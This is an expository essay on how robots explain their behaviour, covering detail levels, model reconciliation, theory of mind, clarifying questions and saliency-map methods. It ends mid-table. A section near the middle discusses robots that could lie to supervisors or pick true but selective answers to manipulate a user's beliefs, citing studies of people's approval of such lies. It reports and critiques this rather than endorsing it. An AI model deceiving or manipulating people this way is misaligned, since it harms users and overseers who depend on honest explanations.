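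With 25 times as many cells, low-detail explanations took about 3 times as long and high-detail ones about 86 times as long, as one would expect if low-detail explanations make little use of the cells. However, each step from low to high detail changed all three axes at once, so the figures do not separate the time added by finer resolution from the time added by longer answers.

The trials provide much less evidence about whether the explanations were good. Sridharan and Meadows report that the robot gave a "reasonably accurate" explanation every time, meaning that it included most of the objects and attributes in a reference explanation computed from complete knowledge. They do not say how many count as "most", and the definition omits actions and relations. An answer that wrongly had the engineer giving the book to the robot would still include all the right objects. The standard also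 doesn't penalize irrelevant additions, so it cannot detect excessive detail, which is the problem the three axes are meant to solve. The later tests on the tabletop robot were stricter because they compared whole literals and penalized extra ones.

### Describing one route in 36 ways

Robots could vary the detail of their reports before this. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, had a mobile robot that escorts visitors and carries objects describe its routes through three connected buildings. They also used three axes, though with somewhat different meanings:

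- Abstraction sets the vocabulary. The robot can use map coordinates, distances and angles, left and right turns, or landmarks such as corridors and kitchens.
- Specificity sets the number of details. The robot can give one overall statement, a summary for each floor, or an account of every stretch of the route.
- Locality sets the part of the route to describe, which can be all of it, one building or floor, or the area around a landmark.

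The robot can describe a route in 36 ways by combining three parameters with four, three and three settings. For a trip from an office on the third floor to one on the seventh, it can tell a researcher about every corridor, the lift, the bridge and the kitchen. It can tell someone who walked with it only on the seventh floor, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

Rosenthal and colleagues generated all 36 versions for 24 routes and counted the words. Detailed accounts averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the most general ones averaged 10 to 18. In the shorter accounts, landmarks took more words than distances, so a more abstract description isn't always shorter. Because no listeners took part, the word counts show that the settings change the output, but not that people get the account they need.

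Sridharan and Meadows object that this method is hard-coded for moving around a building. Their approach keeps knowledge about a particular setting separate from the rest of the program, which is meant to make it easier to adapt from the office to the kitchen. Going from 4 to 100 cells per room took no extra programming of the explanation software. However, they gave up locality, which the robot with the slipping cup needs so that a person can ask it about the pick-up alone.

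The route descriptions also give no reasons. Rosenthal and colleagues mention an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late. The worker might learn from any of the 36 versions where the robot went or how long it took, but not that it had to wait for the lift. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) describes a later system in which a language model narrates a household robot's work and analyses its failures, with different levels of abstraction for users from novices to experts.

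### The simplest description that still answers the question

A robot can search for the shortest sufficient explanation instead of offering a set of levels. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) starts with a person who proposes an alternative plan (a foil) because they do not know some detail that rules it out.

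In one example, a Mars rover returns to its base before collecting a rock sample, and the operator asks why it does not go straight to the rock. Sampling requires a battery level above 75%, but the operator's understanding of the task does not include this requirement.

1. The robot lists the facts the operator might not know about, such as the battery thresholds and whether the rover's storage is full.
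2. It considers simplified versions of its own description, each with some of these facts deleted. If a state is the set of facts `s` and the deleted facts are `D`, the simplified state is `s \ D`, which is everything in `s` that is not in `D`. Deleting conditions makes actions look easier, so plans that would really fail can seem to work.
3. It keeps the versions in which the operator's plan would work, since the operator evidently believes that it would.
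4. It looks for the cheapest set of facts that makes the plan fail when added back to the most simplified of these versions. The same facts then also work for an operator who knows more.

Here the robot only has to explain the 75% threshold. It can leave out the other thresholds and the storage.

The search was tested on standard planning problems. In the rover problems, 12 kinds of fact were hidden. To rule out one alternative plan, the robot had to explain one kind of fact, which meant about 4 changes to the person's picture of the task, compared with 169 for explaining everything. The reduction in length is the more informative result, since one kind of fact is enough by definition: a plan fails as soon as a single condition is unmet. With four alternative plans to rule out, an exhaustive search took 204 seconds on average. A faster method, which repeatedly picks the fact that rules out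 the most plans for the length it adds, took 49 seconds and gave explanations about 5% longer. Both are too slow for conversation. The office robot answers much faster, but it doesn't try to work out what the listener is missing.

Sreedharan and colleagues also demonstrated the idea on a real robot that puts away groceries and needs a person's help to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. When a novice asks why the robot does not finish the job alone, the answer is that it cannot reach. When an expert suggests grasping the jar near the bottom, the answer is that this grasp would make the robot hit the table. Both explanations are faithful to the same plan. "Cannot reach" summarizes the collision problems, much as "in the study" summarizes "in cell c4".

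People can know a fact without seeing what follows from it, so Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, look for the description that takes the least effort to reason about. Their robotic chef cannot bake a cake because it has no whisk and so cannot make the batter. Its planner also deals with slips and arm movements, but the task remains impossible even if the chef ignores these, so it can leave them out of the explanation. The robot may simplify its description only in ways that preserve the fact it is explaining, which here is that no plan produces a cake.

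A study tested this with 180 people in six groups of 30. Everyone read a dialogue about why a trip could not take less than an hour, then answered a question about how to speed it up. One group read a fully simplified explanation, and another read one based on the full description. The study excluded people who ran out of time or failed a check that they had read the instructions.

| | Simplified | Full |
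|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 1,493 | 4,596 |
| People left after exclusions | 27 | 21 |
| Correct answers | 22 | 18 |
| Average time for those who were correct | 238 seconds | 394 seconds |
| Satisfied with the explanation | 85% | 90% |

Simplification clearly saved time. The researchers also see an advantage in correct answers, but this depends on who is counted. Among the people who remained, 81% of those given the simplified text and 86% of those given the full text were correct. Of the original 30 in each group, 73% and 60% were correct. This second comparison is fairer if the longer text caused people to run out of time.

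The other four groups each read an explanation that lacked one type of simplification, and length was a poor guide to difficulty. The explanation that kept actions irrelevant to the question had 2,274 characters and took 370 seconds on average. The one that kept extra facts was longer, at 3,211 characters, but took only 300 seconds. A robot that has to shorten an explanation should therefore cut the irrelevant actions first.

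A shorter explanation can also take more effort to follow. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete descriptions of a trained agent's behavior with contrastive descriptions of how it differs from another agent the reader already knew. Complete descriptions generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. Readers of the contrastive descriptions had to keep the other agent in mind.

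When people write such explanations themselves, they tend to mention few constraints. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, asked 20 people why one plan was worse than another, or why a task had become impossible. Of the 160 explanations, 151 cited at least one feature that the researchers could remove from the problem's description, such as a weight limit on a bridge. This is unsurprising, since almost any reason would mention some condition or duration. The number of features cited is more useful for designers. Of these 151 explanations, 71 cited one feature and 43 cited two. But 48 of the 265 features cited made no difference to the result. For example, several people blamed the time a satellite needed to switch on an instrument, although it could do this while doing something else.

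### Who should choose the level?

The office robot lets the user choose the level of detail. It looks for cues such as "very briefly" or "more detailed", and otherwise keeps the level it used last. This is simple and gives people control, but "more detail" could refer to any of the three axes. Someone who hears that the robot took the longer corridor may want to know what else it considered, but get a list of cells instead. The office robot could ask whether the person wants more reasons or exact positions, much as the tabletop robot asks which object they mean. A novice also may not know that there is more to ask for.

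Designers could instead set the level by role. Chiossi, Rasch and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent*, suggest that an operator needs to know what a robot arm is about to do, while a supervisor may benefit more from knowing its priorities. Roles are a crude guide, since a supervisor standing next to the arm also needs to know where it will move. Li and colleagues propose that the robot adjust the level continuously, for example by tracking people's gaze, and say less when the task is familiar or urgent. Neither group has tested whether its approach leads to better explanations.

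A person's question is often better evidence of the level of detail they need than their job is. Proposing a low grasp on the sugar jar shows that a person thinks about grasps, and asking about cell c4 shows that they think in cells. A sensible default is to answer in the vocabulary of the question and use a finer one only if that answer would tell the person nothing new.

The robot can then adjust the level of detail based on feedback, but if it relies on satisfaction ratings, it could learn to say too much. In the study of the one-hour trip, the people who read the longest explanation were the most satisfied, even though they took the longest to find the answer. A better signal would be whether people have to ask again or can correctly predict what the robot will do next. This would also help to reveal when the listener's picture of the task is wrong rather than incomplete, which no level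 of detail can fix.

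## Fitting the explanation to what the listener believes

An answer can be true, complete and at the right level of detail but still not address what puzzles the listener. In *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Theory of Mind for Transparency in HRI*, Jakubczak, Sridharan and Mansouri give the example of a simulated household robot whose user, Mary, asks for her cookbook, which she keeps in a box in the kitchen. The robot finds a crossword puzzle in the box and eventually finds the book in the living room. Mary asks why the robot went there. The tabletop robot's procedure would produce something like "I had to pick up the cookbook, and I was not in the living room." This is accurate, but it doesn't address the reason Mary is puzzled, which is that she believes the book is in the kitchen.

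To fit its explanation to Mary's beliefs, the robot needs to estimate them. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to oneself and others. This robot's theory-of-mind model is a second logic program in the same format as its own, with rules and a history of observations that represent Mary's. The rules include her defaults, her initial beliefs and how her beliefs change. When the robot runs the solver on this program, the answer set is its estimate of her current beliefs.

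### Limiting the answer to where beliefs differ

The robot compares the two sets of beliefs to decide which objects its answer should mention.

1. It collects objects from the question and the goal. The question is about the robot being in the living room, so it takes the robot and every room. The goal is to have the cookbook in hand, which adds the cookbook.
2. It works out Mary's beliefs about these objects and looks for any that conflict with its own. Mary believes that the cookbook is in the kitchen, and the robot believes that it is in the living room.
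3. If there are conflicts, it keeps only the objects they mention. The bedroom and the robot itself drop out, leaving the cookbook, the kitchen and the living room.
4. It restricts its vocabulary, rules and history to what remains, and builds the answer from the literals that are left.

The robot answers that it found the cookbook in the living room, possibly because someone had moved it there from the kitchen. "Possibly" is appropriate because nobody saw the book being moved. (The published trace swaps the rooms in its two observations.)

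This answer leaves out the box, although Mary also wrongly believes that the cookbook is in it. Neither her question nor the goal mentions a box, so the robot never compares their beliefs about it. She has to ask separately what was in the box. The robot then starts from the box and every object in the house, finds conflicting beliefs about the cookbook and the crossword puzzle, and drops the crime novel. It answers that the puzzle was in the box.

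The filter works well when a false belief about an object named in the question causes the confusion. As defined, it detects only conflicts, so it would miss that Mary had no idea where the book was. It also compares facts about the world, not rules. Someone who agrees with the robot about where everything is may still find its behaviour strange because they do not know what an action requires.

### Correcting the listener's picture of the task

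*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) covers both cases by treating an explanation as a correction to the listener's planning model. This model consists of the starting state, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of each action. The robot looks for the smallest correction that makes its plan the best one in the listener's model.

Let `R` be the robot's planning model and `H` its version of the person's model. `C(π, M)` is the cost of plan `π` in model `M`, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and `C*(M)` is the lowest cost of any plan in `M`. The robot's plan is the best in its own model, so `C(π, R) = C*(R)`, but the person sees a better one, so `C(π, H) > C*(H)`. The robot searches for a set of edits that turns `H` into a new model `H′` and meets three conditions.

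1. Each edit either adds something that is in `R` or removes something that is not.
2. In the new model, the robot's plan is optimal: `C(π, H′) = C*(H′)`.
3. No smaller set of edits meets the first two conditions.

Their example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which must tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To take a block to another place, the robot picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. The person knows none of these requirements and thinks tucking the arm is a waste of time.

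| What the person learns | Shortest plan in their model | Is the robot's plan now optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | No, tucking looks unnecessary |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | No, the robot never seems to crouch |
| Moving requires both | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | No, crouching seems to be missing |
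| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | Yes |

The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan stops making sense to them, even though both facts are true. The two-part explanation in the last row avoids this problem because the plan remains optimal whatever else the person learns about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation with this property monotonic.

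The search was tested on standard planning problems. The "human" models were created by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the robot's model. The table shows the number of edits.

| Problems | Full list of differences | Smallest explanation | Smallest monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Planetary rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Deliveries | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

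In the first two domains, the explanations are much shorter than the full list of differences, and one that lasts needs at most a few extra edits. The delivery problems show that how much shorter they are depends on how many of the differences affect the plan. People's real misunderstandings are unlikely to be random, so the figures are a poor guide to how long explanations would be in practice. The search can also be slow, because the robot has to check whether its plan is optimal in each candidate model. In one block-stacking problem, going from 3 differences to 10 raised the search time from 18 seconds to almost two hours.

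### Two studies with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which a robot inside a damaged building has an accurate map and its human commander has an old one.

In the first study, people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. The 12 people who only had to show that each route was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. Another 10, who also had to use as little information as possible, mostly marked the smallest sufficient set. This shows that people can find minimal explanations when they try. It is weaker evidence that they would naturally explain this way, since the instructions told them to correct the map. Many participants added notes anyway, and some compared the costs of different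 routes.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal. They earned 50 points for each correct judgement, and lost 20 for each mistake and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. However, the researchers had given participants the old map, so the robot had exact information on their beliefs about the building, which is hard to get outside an experiment.

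People also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to people not being perfect planners. The second reason conflicts with the theory's assumption that the listener can work out the best plan from a correct model.

A listener may also not want proof that a plan is optimal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans, and points out that no algorithm can always find them for systems that mix separate actions with continuous change. Mary would be satisfied to learn that the book was in the living room, without proof that no better trip existed.

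A robot can sometimes avoid explaining by doing what the person expects. In the mock mission, the expected routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes, which took about 2.5 corrections to explain. Given these figures, explaining is usually the better choice.

### Explanation as a change of belief

*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) gives a more general account that doesn't involve plans. In its example, three people share a house with a hole in the roof, and one morning the floor is wet. Bob knew about the hole but slept through the rain. Tom saw the rain but was away when the others found the hole. The third housemate, who knows both facts, tells Bob that it rained and tells Tom about the hole, because either explanation would be useless to the man who already knew it.

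On their definition, `α` explains `β` to a person if, after revising their beliefs to include `α`, the person believes `β` and their beliefs are still consistent:

```
[α](B β ∧ ¬B ⊥)
```

Here `B` means "the person believes", `[α]` means "after the person revises their beliefs by `α`", and `⊥` is a contradiction. Revision matters because an explanation may contradict what the person already believed, as "it rained" contradicts Bob's belief that the night was dry. A weaker kind of explanation, such as "someone may have moved your cookbook", only makes the person stop believing that `β` is false.

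Shvo and colleagues' account applies to any belief and any listener, while model reconciliation applies only to plans but comes with an algorithm. Chakraborti and colleagues require every edit to agree with the robot's own model. Shvo and colleagues allow a false statement to be an explanation if it would produce the right belief, and treat truthfulness as a separate standard for judging how good the explanation is. For example, falsely telling Bob that Tom had poured water on the floor might still explain the wet floor to him.

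### When the estimate of the listener is wrong

All these methods depend on an accurate estimate of what the listener believes. Shvo and colleagues show how an explanation to Bob goes wrong when the housemate misjudges what he believes.

| The housemate's mistake | What Bob hears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets that Bob knows about the hole | It rained, and there is a hole | More than he needed |
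| Thinks he knows about the rain but not the hole | There is a hole | Nothing new, so the floor is still a mystery |
| Thinks he already knows the floor is wet | Nothing | No explanation at all |

The first mistake wastes a little of Bob's time, while the other two leave him without an explanation, so a robot that is unsure should say slightly too much rather than slightly too little. Researchers have formalized this idea with explanations that work for every model in a set of models the user might have. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) instead uses people's feedback on the robot's actions to train a stand-in for the user's model in advance, which then predicts an explanation's effect.

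A question also contains evidence about what the person asking it believes. "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" suggests that the speaker thinks the robot can see a greenish cup. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use this evidence to avoid building a full user model for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. A language model extracts the object and the action from the question, and the software checks them in order.

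1. If the object is not in the robot's database, the robot says that it does not know such objects.
2. If the action is possible now, it says so.
3. If the robot has not located the object in the scene, it says that.
4. If the action has an unmet condition, it names the condition. Otherwise, it says that nobody has trained it to do this.

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot updates its model. This fixes a weakness of the 2017 method, in which every edit brings the person's model closer to the robot's, even when the robot is wrong. However, the robot may also accept mistaken corrections.

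Besch and colleagues tested 40 situations three times each on a simulated copy of the robot. Their system was right every time about whether an object was missing from the robot's model, but only 79% of the time about unmet conditions. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as `ikea_bagganas` for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a short dictionary of these names raised the figure to 92%. The same language model did considerably worse with only the camera image and without the robot's models, so common sense was not enough to explain what the robot believed. They leave a user study for future work.

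### Asking what the person meant

Sometimes the robot cannot tell which object a person is talking about, let alone what they believe about it. *Answer me this* (Mota and Sridharan, 2021) describes how the tabletop robot chooses a clarifying question. The robot applies three heuristics in order and stops when one candidate is left.

1. **Least ambiguity.** Prefer attributes that leave the fewest matching objects.
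2. **Least confusion.** Prefer the question with the fewest attributes.
3. **Highest rank.** Prefer attributes that people like to use and the robot detects well.

The rank is a weighted sum, `α × human preference + β × detection`. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, colour scores 0.66 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9), size 0.50 and shape 0.36. Mota and Sridharan call the second quantity "detection complexity" and describe it as difficulty, but a higher value raises the rank, so it must measure how easy detection is.

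Suppose a scene contains a yellow duck, cylinder and block, all medium-sized, and a person says, "Please pick up the yellow object." The robot asks, "What is the shape of the yellow object?" because asking about size would not help. If the person instead wants a mug put on the yellow object, the robot first uses its rules to eliminate the duck, which has an irregular surface, and the cylinder, which has something on top of it. It then asks, "Should I move mug on top of the yellow block?"

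Such guesses can be wrong. When the person wants the yellow object on the green cube, the robot suggests the duck because it is the easiest to move, without considering what the person might want. The person means the cylinder, which is under two other objects. The mistake does little harm because the robot asks, and the person can say no.

In tests on 200 simulated scenes with 2 to 10 ambiguous objects, the method needed one question, while a baseline that chose attributes at random needed at least two. The method also used fewer attributes and gave more accurate answers after the first question, and the robot's rules improved accuracy further. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and the tests involved no people. Real users might not know whether to call a mug medium or small.

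### What the smallest answer leaves out

A short explanation can leave a misunderstanding in place because the plan can be justified without correcting it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, imagine a supervisor who asks a robot in a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans a roundabout route and explains that rubble blocks the direct ones in two places. Later the supervisor notices that a wall by the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't go through the gap. The robot then has to tell the supervisor that rubble blocks that way too.

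A different pair of facts would have justified the route even after the supervisor heard about the wall. Both pairs are the same length, so a search that only counts edits ranks them equally. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value such theoretically equivalent explanations differently. A monotonic explanation would have helped here, but it only ensures that the plan stays justified as the listener learns more. Suppose the household robot had left Mary's cookbook in the living room the day before. "The book was in the living room" would fully justify the trip, but Mary would still want to know who had put it there.

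If the robot may also say false things, its explanation can be even shorter. It could tell the supervisor that there is no door between it and the pool, or that rubble blocks the door. Either lie would satisfy the supervisor with one edit, while the truth takes two. As Kambhampati told ASU News in *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019), "once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it". The plan need not be good, since the robot can search for any picture of the world in which its plan looks best.

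Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about a similar lie in an imagined rescue team. Opinion was divided, but about 60% approved when the teammate being lied to was a robot. If the teammate would later find out, approval disappeared unless the teammate was a robot. Participants read in the question that the lie explained the plan more effectively, which may have made it easier to approve.

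People were much more comfortable with an explanation that was true of the building but had played no part in how the speaker chose the route, such as "the left and right blocks do not connect". Only 15% objected to giving this explanation to a human teammate.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati respond to the worry about deception in two ways. First, they argue that a robot of this kind lies only if someone programs it to, because the original method allows only edits that agree with the robot's model. They make an exception for facts omitted to keep an explanation short. Second, they argue that people deal with the same robot many times, so a lie that helps once can destroy trust later. They compare this to medicine, where doctors deceive patients for the patients' own good less than they once did, partly because it eroded trust. Designers should therefore avoid deception or get people's consent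 to it in advance.

The first reply is convincing about false statements, but the exception is large, because a robot with an accurate model of its user can pick, from many true answers, the one most likely to end the conversation. Shvo and colleagues suggest preferring explanations that require the least change to the listener's beliefs. Such explanations are easier to accept, but they also favour whatever the listener already tends to think.

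Current studies would probably miss this. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of theory of mind between people and robots. All eight collected human judgements, which the review counted as a test of plausibility, but none checked whether the robot's explanations matched its internal reasoning. Researchers can check this for a robot that reasons with rules by using its saved answer sets, as Dodampegama and Sridharan did with the household agent. They could also show users the true answers that the robot could have given but didn't, and ask whether they would have preferred one of them.

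## How feature attribution explains a learned model

When one of the tabletop robot's neural networks predicts that a stack will fall, the robot has no rule to cite, because a trained network contains only numbers. Feature attribution can still show which parts of the image led to that prediction.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the model as a function `f` that turns an input `x = (x₁, …, xₙ)` into a number, such as the probability that the stack will fall. It defines an attribution as a list of numbers `(a₁, …, aₙ)`, where `aᵢ` is the contribution of `xᵢ` to `f(x)`. In an image, the inputs can be single pixels or larger patches, and colouring them by their contributions gives a saliency map. The definition leaves open what "contribution" means, and each attribution method defines it differently.

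### Five methods

The simplest method, gradient saliency, scores an input by how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly:

```
aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ
```

Using gradients as scores takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives every score, but it fails where the output has levelled off. For example, if `f(x) = min(x, 1)` and `x` is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output would drop from 1 to 0 if `x` were 0.

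Integrated gradients avoids this by comparing the input with a baseline `x′` that represents the absence of information. For images, the baseline is often a black image.

```
aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα
```

The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually give a good approximation.

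Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter `k` in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid `Aᵏ` that records where the filter detects its pattern.

```
wₖ  = average of ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ over the grid
map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)
```

The map is bright in regions where the network found patterns that raise the output.

LIME makes many altered copies `z` of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a straight-line approximation to the results. The weights of that approximation are the scores.

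```
choose b and w to minimise:
average of (f(z) − b − w·z)² over copies z near x, plus λ‖w‖²
```

The last term keeps the weights small. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on models without gradients.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and `v(S)` is the model's output when it receives only the inputs in the set `S`.

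```
aᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]
     (summed over every set S that leaves out i)
```

An input's score is the average change in the model's output when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. SHAP, the best-known version for learned models, fills in the inputs not yet added with values from the training data. A model with n inputs has `2ⁿ` possible sets of inputs, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of the orders.

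### A worked example

Suppose `f = x₁ × x₂`, where `x₁` is 1 if a robot's gripper is closed and `x₂` is 1 if there is a cup between its fingers. The output is 1 only if the robot is holding the cup. Integrated gradients explains the output at (1,1) relative to the baseline (0,0) in four steps.

1. Every point on the line from (0,0) to (1,1) has the form `(α, α)`.
2. The gradient for `x₁` is `x₂`, which equals `α` at that point.
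3. The average of `α` between 0 and 1 is ½.
4. `x₁` moved by 1, so its score is 1 × ½ = ½. By the same argument, `x₂` also scores ½.

The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness. Shapley values give the same result here, because whichever input comes second accounts for the whole change in output, and each comes second in half of the orders.

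The plain gradient at (1,1) gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the output. They are still correct as sensitivities, since raising either input by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.01. Integrated gradients has a different purpose, which is to divide credit for the output among the inputs.

Even methods that divide credit can disagree. For `f = min(x₁, x₂)` at (1,3), again with (0,0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to `x₁`, because `x₁` is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective" and defend integrated gradients by showing that it satisfies certain axioms, one of which is that inputs with identical roles should get identical scores. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claim that only integrated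 gradients meets the requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the argument with four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out the method within a class of alternatives. These proofs show which method follows from which principles, but someone who wants to know why a robot dropped a cup may not need scores that obey those principles.

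### Why the baseline matters

In the gripper example, moving the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0) gives the cup all the credit. The gripper is now closed in both the baseline and the input, so `x₁` scores 0. With (0,1) as the baseline, the gripper gets all the credit. The baseline therefore works much like the foil in a why question. Both facts matter when the comparison is with an open, empty gripper, but only the cup matters when it is with a closed, empty one.

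Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero. The output criterion doesn't help here, because the output is zero at all three baselines. The signal criterion is hard to apply to images. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, because the formula multiplies by `xᵢ − x′ᵢ`, even though a black image seems to contain no information. If a robot steered around a black cable, a heatmap with this baseline could highlight the table beside the cable but not the cable.

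### Heatmaps for game-playing agents

Researchers first tried saliency maps on agents that play Atari video games from screen pixels. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues found gradient maps of these agents hard to interpret, so they blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed (*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, 2017).

```
I′    = I × (1 − M) + blurred(I) × M
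score = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²
```

Here `I` is the current frame, `M` is a mask that is strongest at the chosen spot and fades around it, and `π` is the list of numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. Blurring a ball leaves it on the screen but makes its position less certain. The network might respond to a black square in its place as if it were a new object.

In their best test, the researchers knew in advance what the heatmaps should show. They added "hint" pixels to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would probably make, and trained some agents with these hints and others with random ones. Both groups played well, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The heatmaps clearly distinguished them, because only the first group's maps highlighted the hints. Heatmaps also helped diagnose a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent, whose map showed little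 response to the ghosts. The researchers then checked the rewards and noticed that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

Most interpretations of saliency maps are not tested by experiment. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that cited saliency maps as evidence. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three were tested with a further experiment. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations using versions of the games in which they could move objects and change the score.

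| Explanation suggested by the map | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In Breakout, the agent aims at a tunnel through the bricks | They shifted the bricks, with the tunnel intact | The tunnel was dimmer on the left and brighter on the right |
| In Amidar, a maze game, the agent uses the displayed score as a guide | They reset, randomised, froze or counted down the score | The agent did worse, but the map hardly changed |
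| In Amidar, the agent watches for nearby enemies | They moved enemies closer and further away | Brightness had almost no relation to distance |

In the third case, recordings of ordinary play did show a modest correlation between distance and brightness for one of the five enemies (−0.275, brighter when nearer). When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was only −0.028.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not for explaining. Their second experiment supports the maps more than this conclusion suggests. The map highlighted the score, and tampering with the score did harm the agent's play, so the map correctly showed that the score mattered, though not how. The Breakout result likewise refutes a general claim about tunnels, but the original map may still have been accurate for its own frame. The hint pixels worked so well because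 whether the agent uses the hints is a question about where its information comes from, the only kind of question a heatmap can address.

### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

An edge detector is a simple image filter that has learned nothing about birds, yet its outline of a bird looks convincing, as a heatmap's does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore used two tests to check whether saliency maps change when the network's knowledge is destroyed.

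In the first test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image. For a large photo classifier, this took 17 stages. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network is no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

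The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative values on the way back through the network. In the first test, its maps barely changed even when every parameter was random, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the outline of the bird remained visible through several more stages. A linear model `f = w·x` shows why the outline remained. With a black baseline, each pixel's score is `wᵢxᵢ`, so if the weights are random, the map is a noisy copy of the photograph. Someone looking at it could easily conclude that the network had detected the bird.

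In reply to the criticism, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that the explanations from all methods that leave gradients unmodified do change when the model's parameters are randomized. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) accepted the criticism and changed two methods, including the product of gradient and input, so that the faint outline disappears.

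*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the tests. If a picture contains only one object, nearly any map will highlight it, whether or not the network is trained. The researchers therefore built images with two objects and trained one network to classify the first and another to classify the second. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave clearly different maps for an untrained network. This is a good argument that the test result depends on the task, but it does not show that guided backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed after the network's learned weights were randomized.

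Randomisation has since become a routine check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that locate objects in a scene, as a robot's vision software must. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because the plain gradient passes but gives a score of zero wherever the output has levelled off.

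### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, nor does a zero score imply that the feature makes no difference. People often interpret the scores in these ways.

One input is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Suppose two networks use the force of a robot's grip to predict its chance of keeping hold of a cup. The current force is 1 and the baseline is 0.

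| Grip force | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
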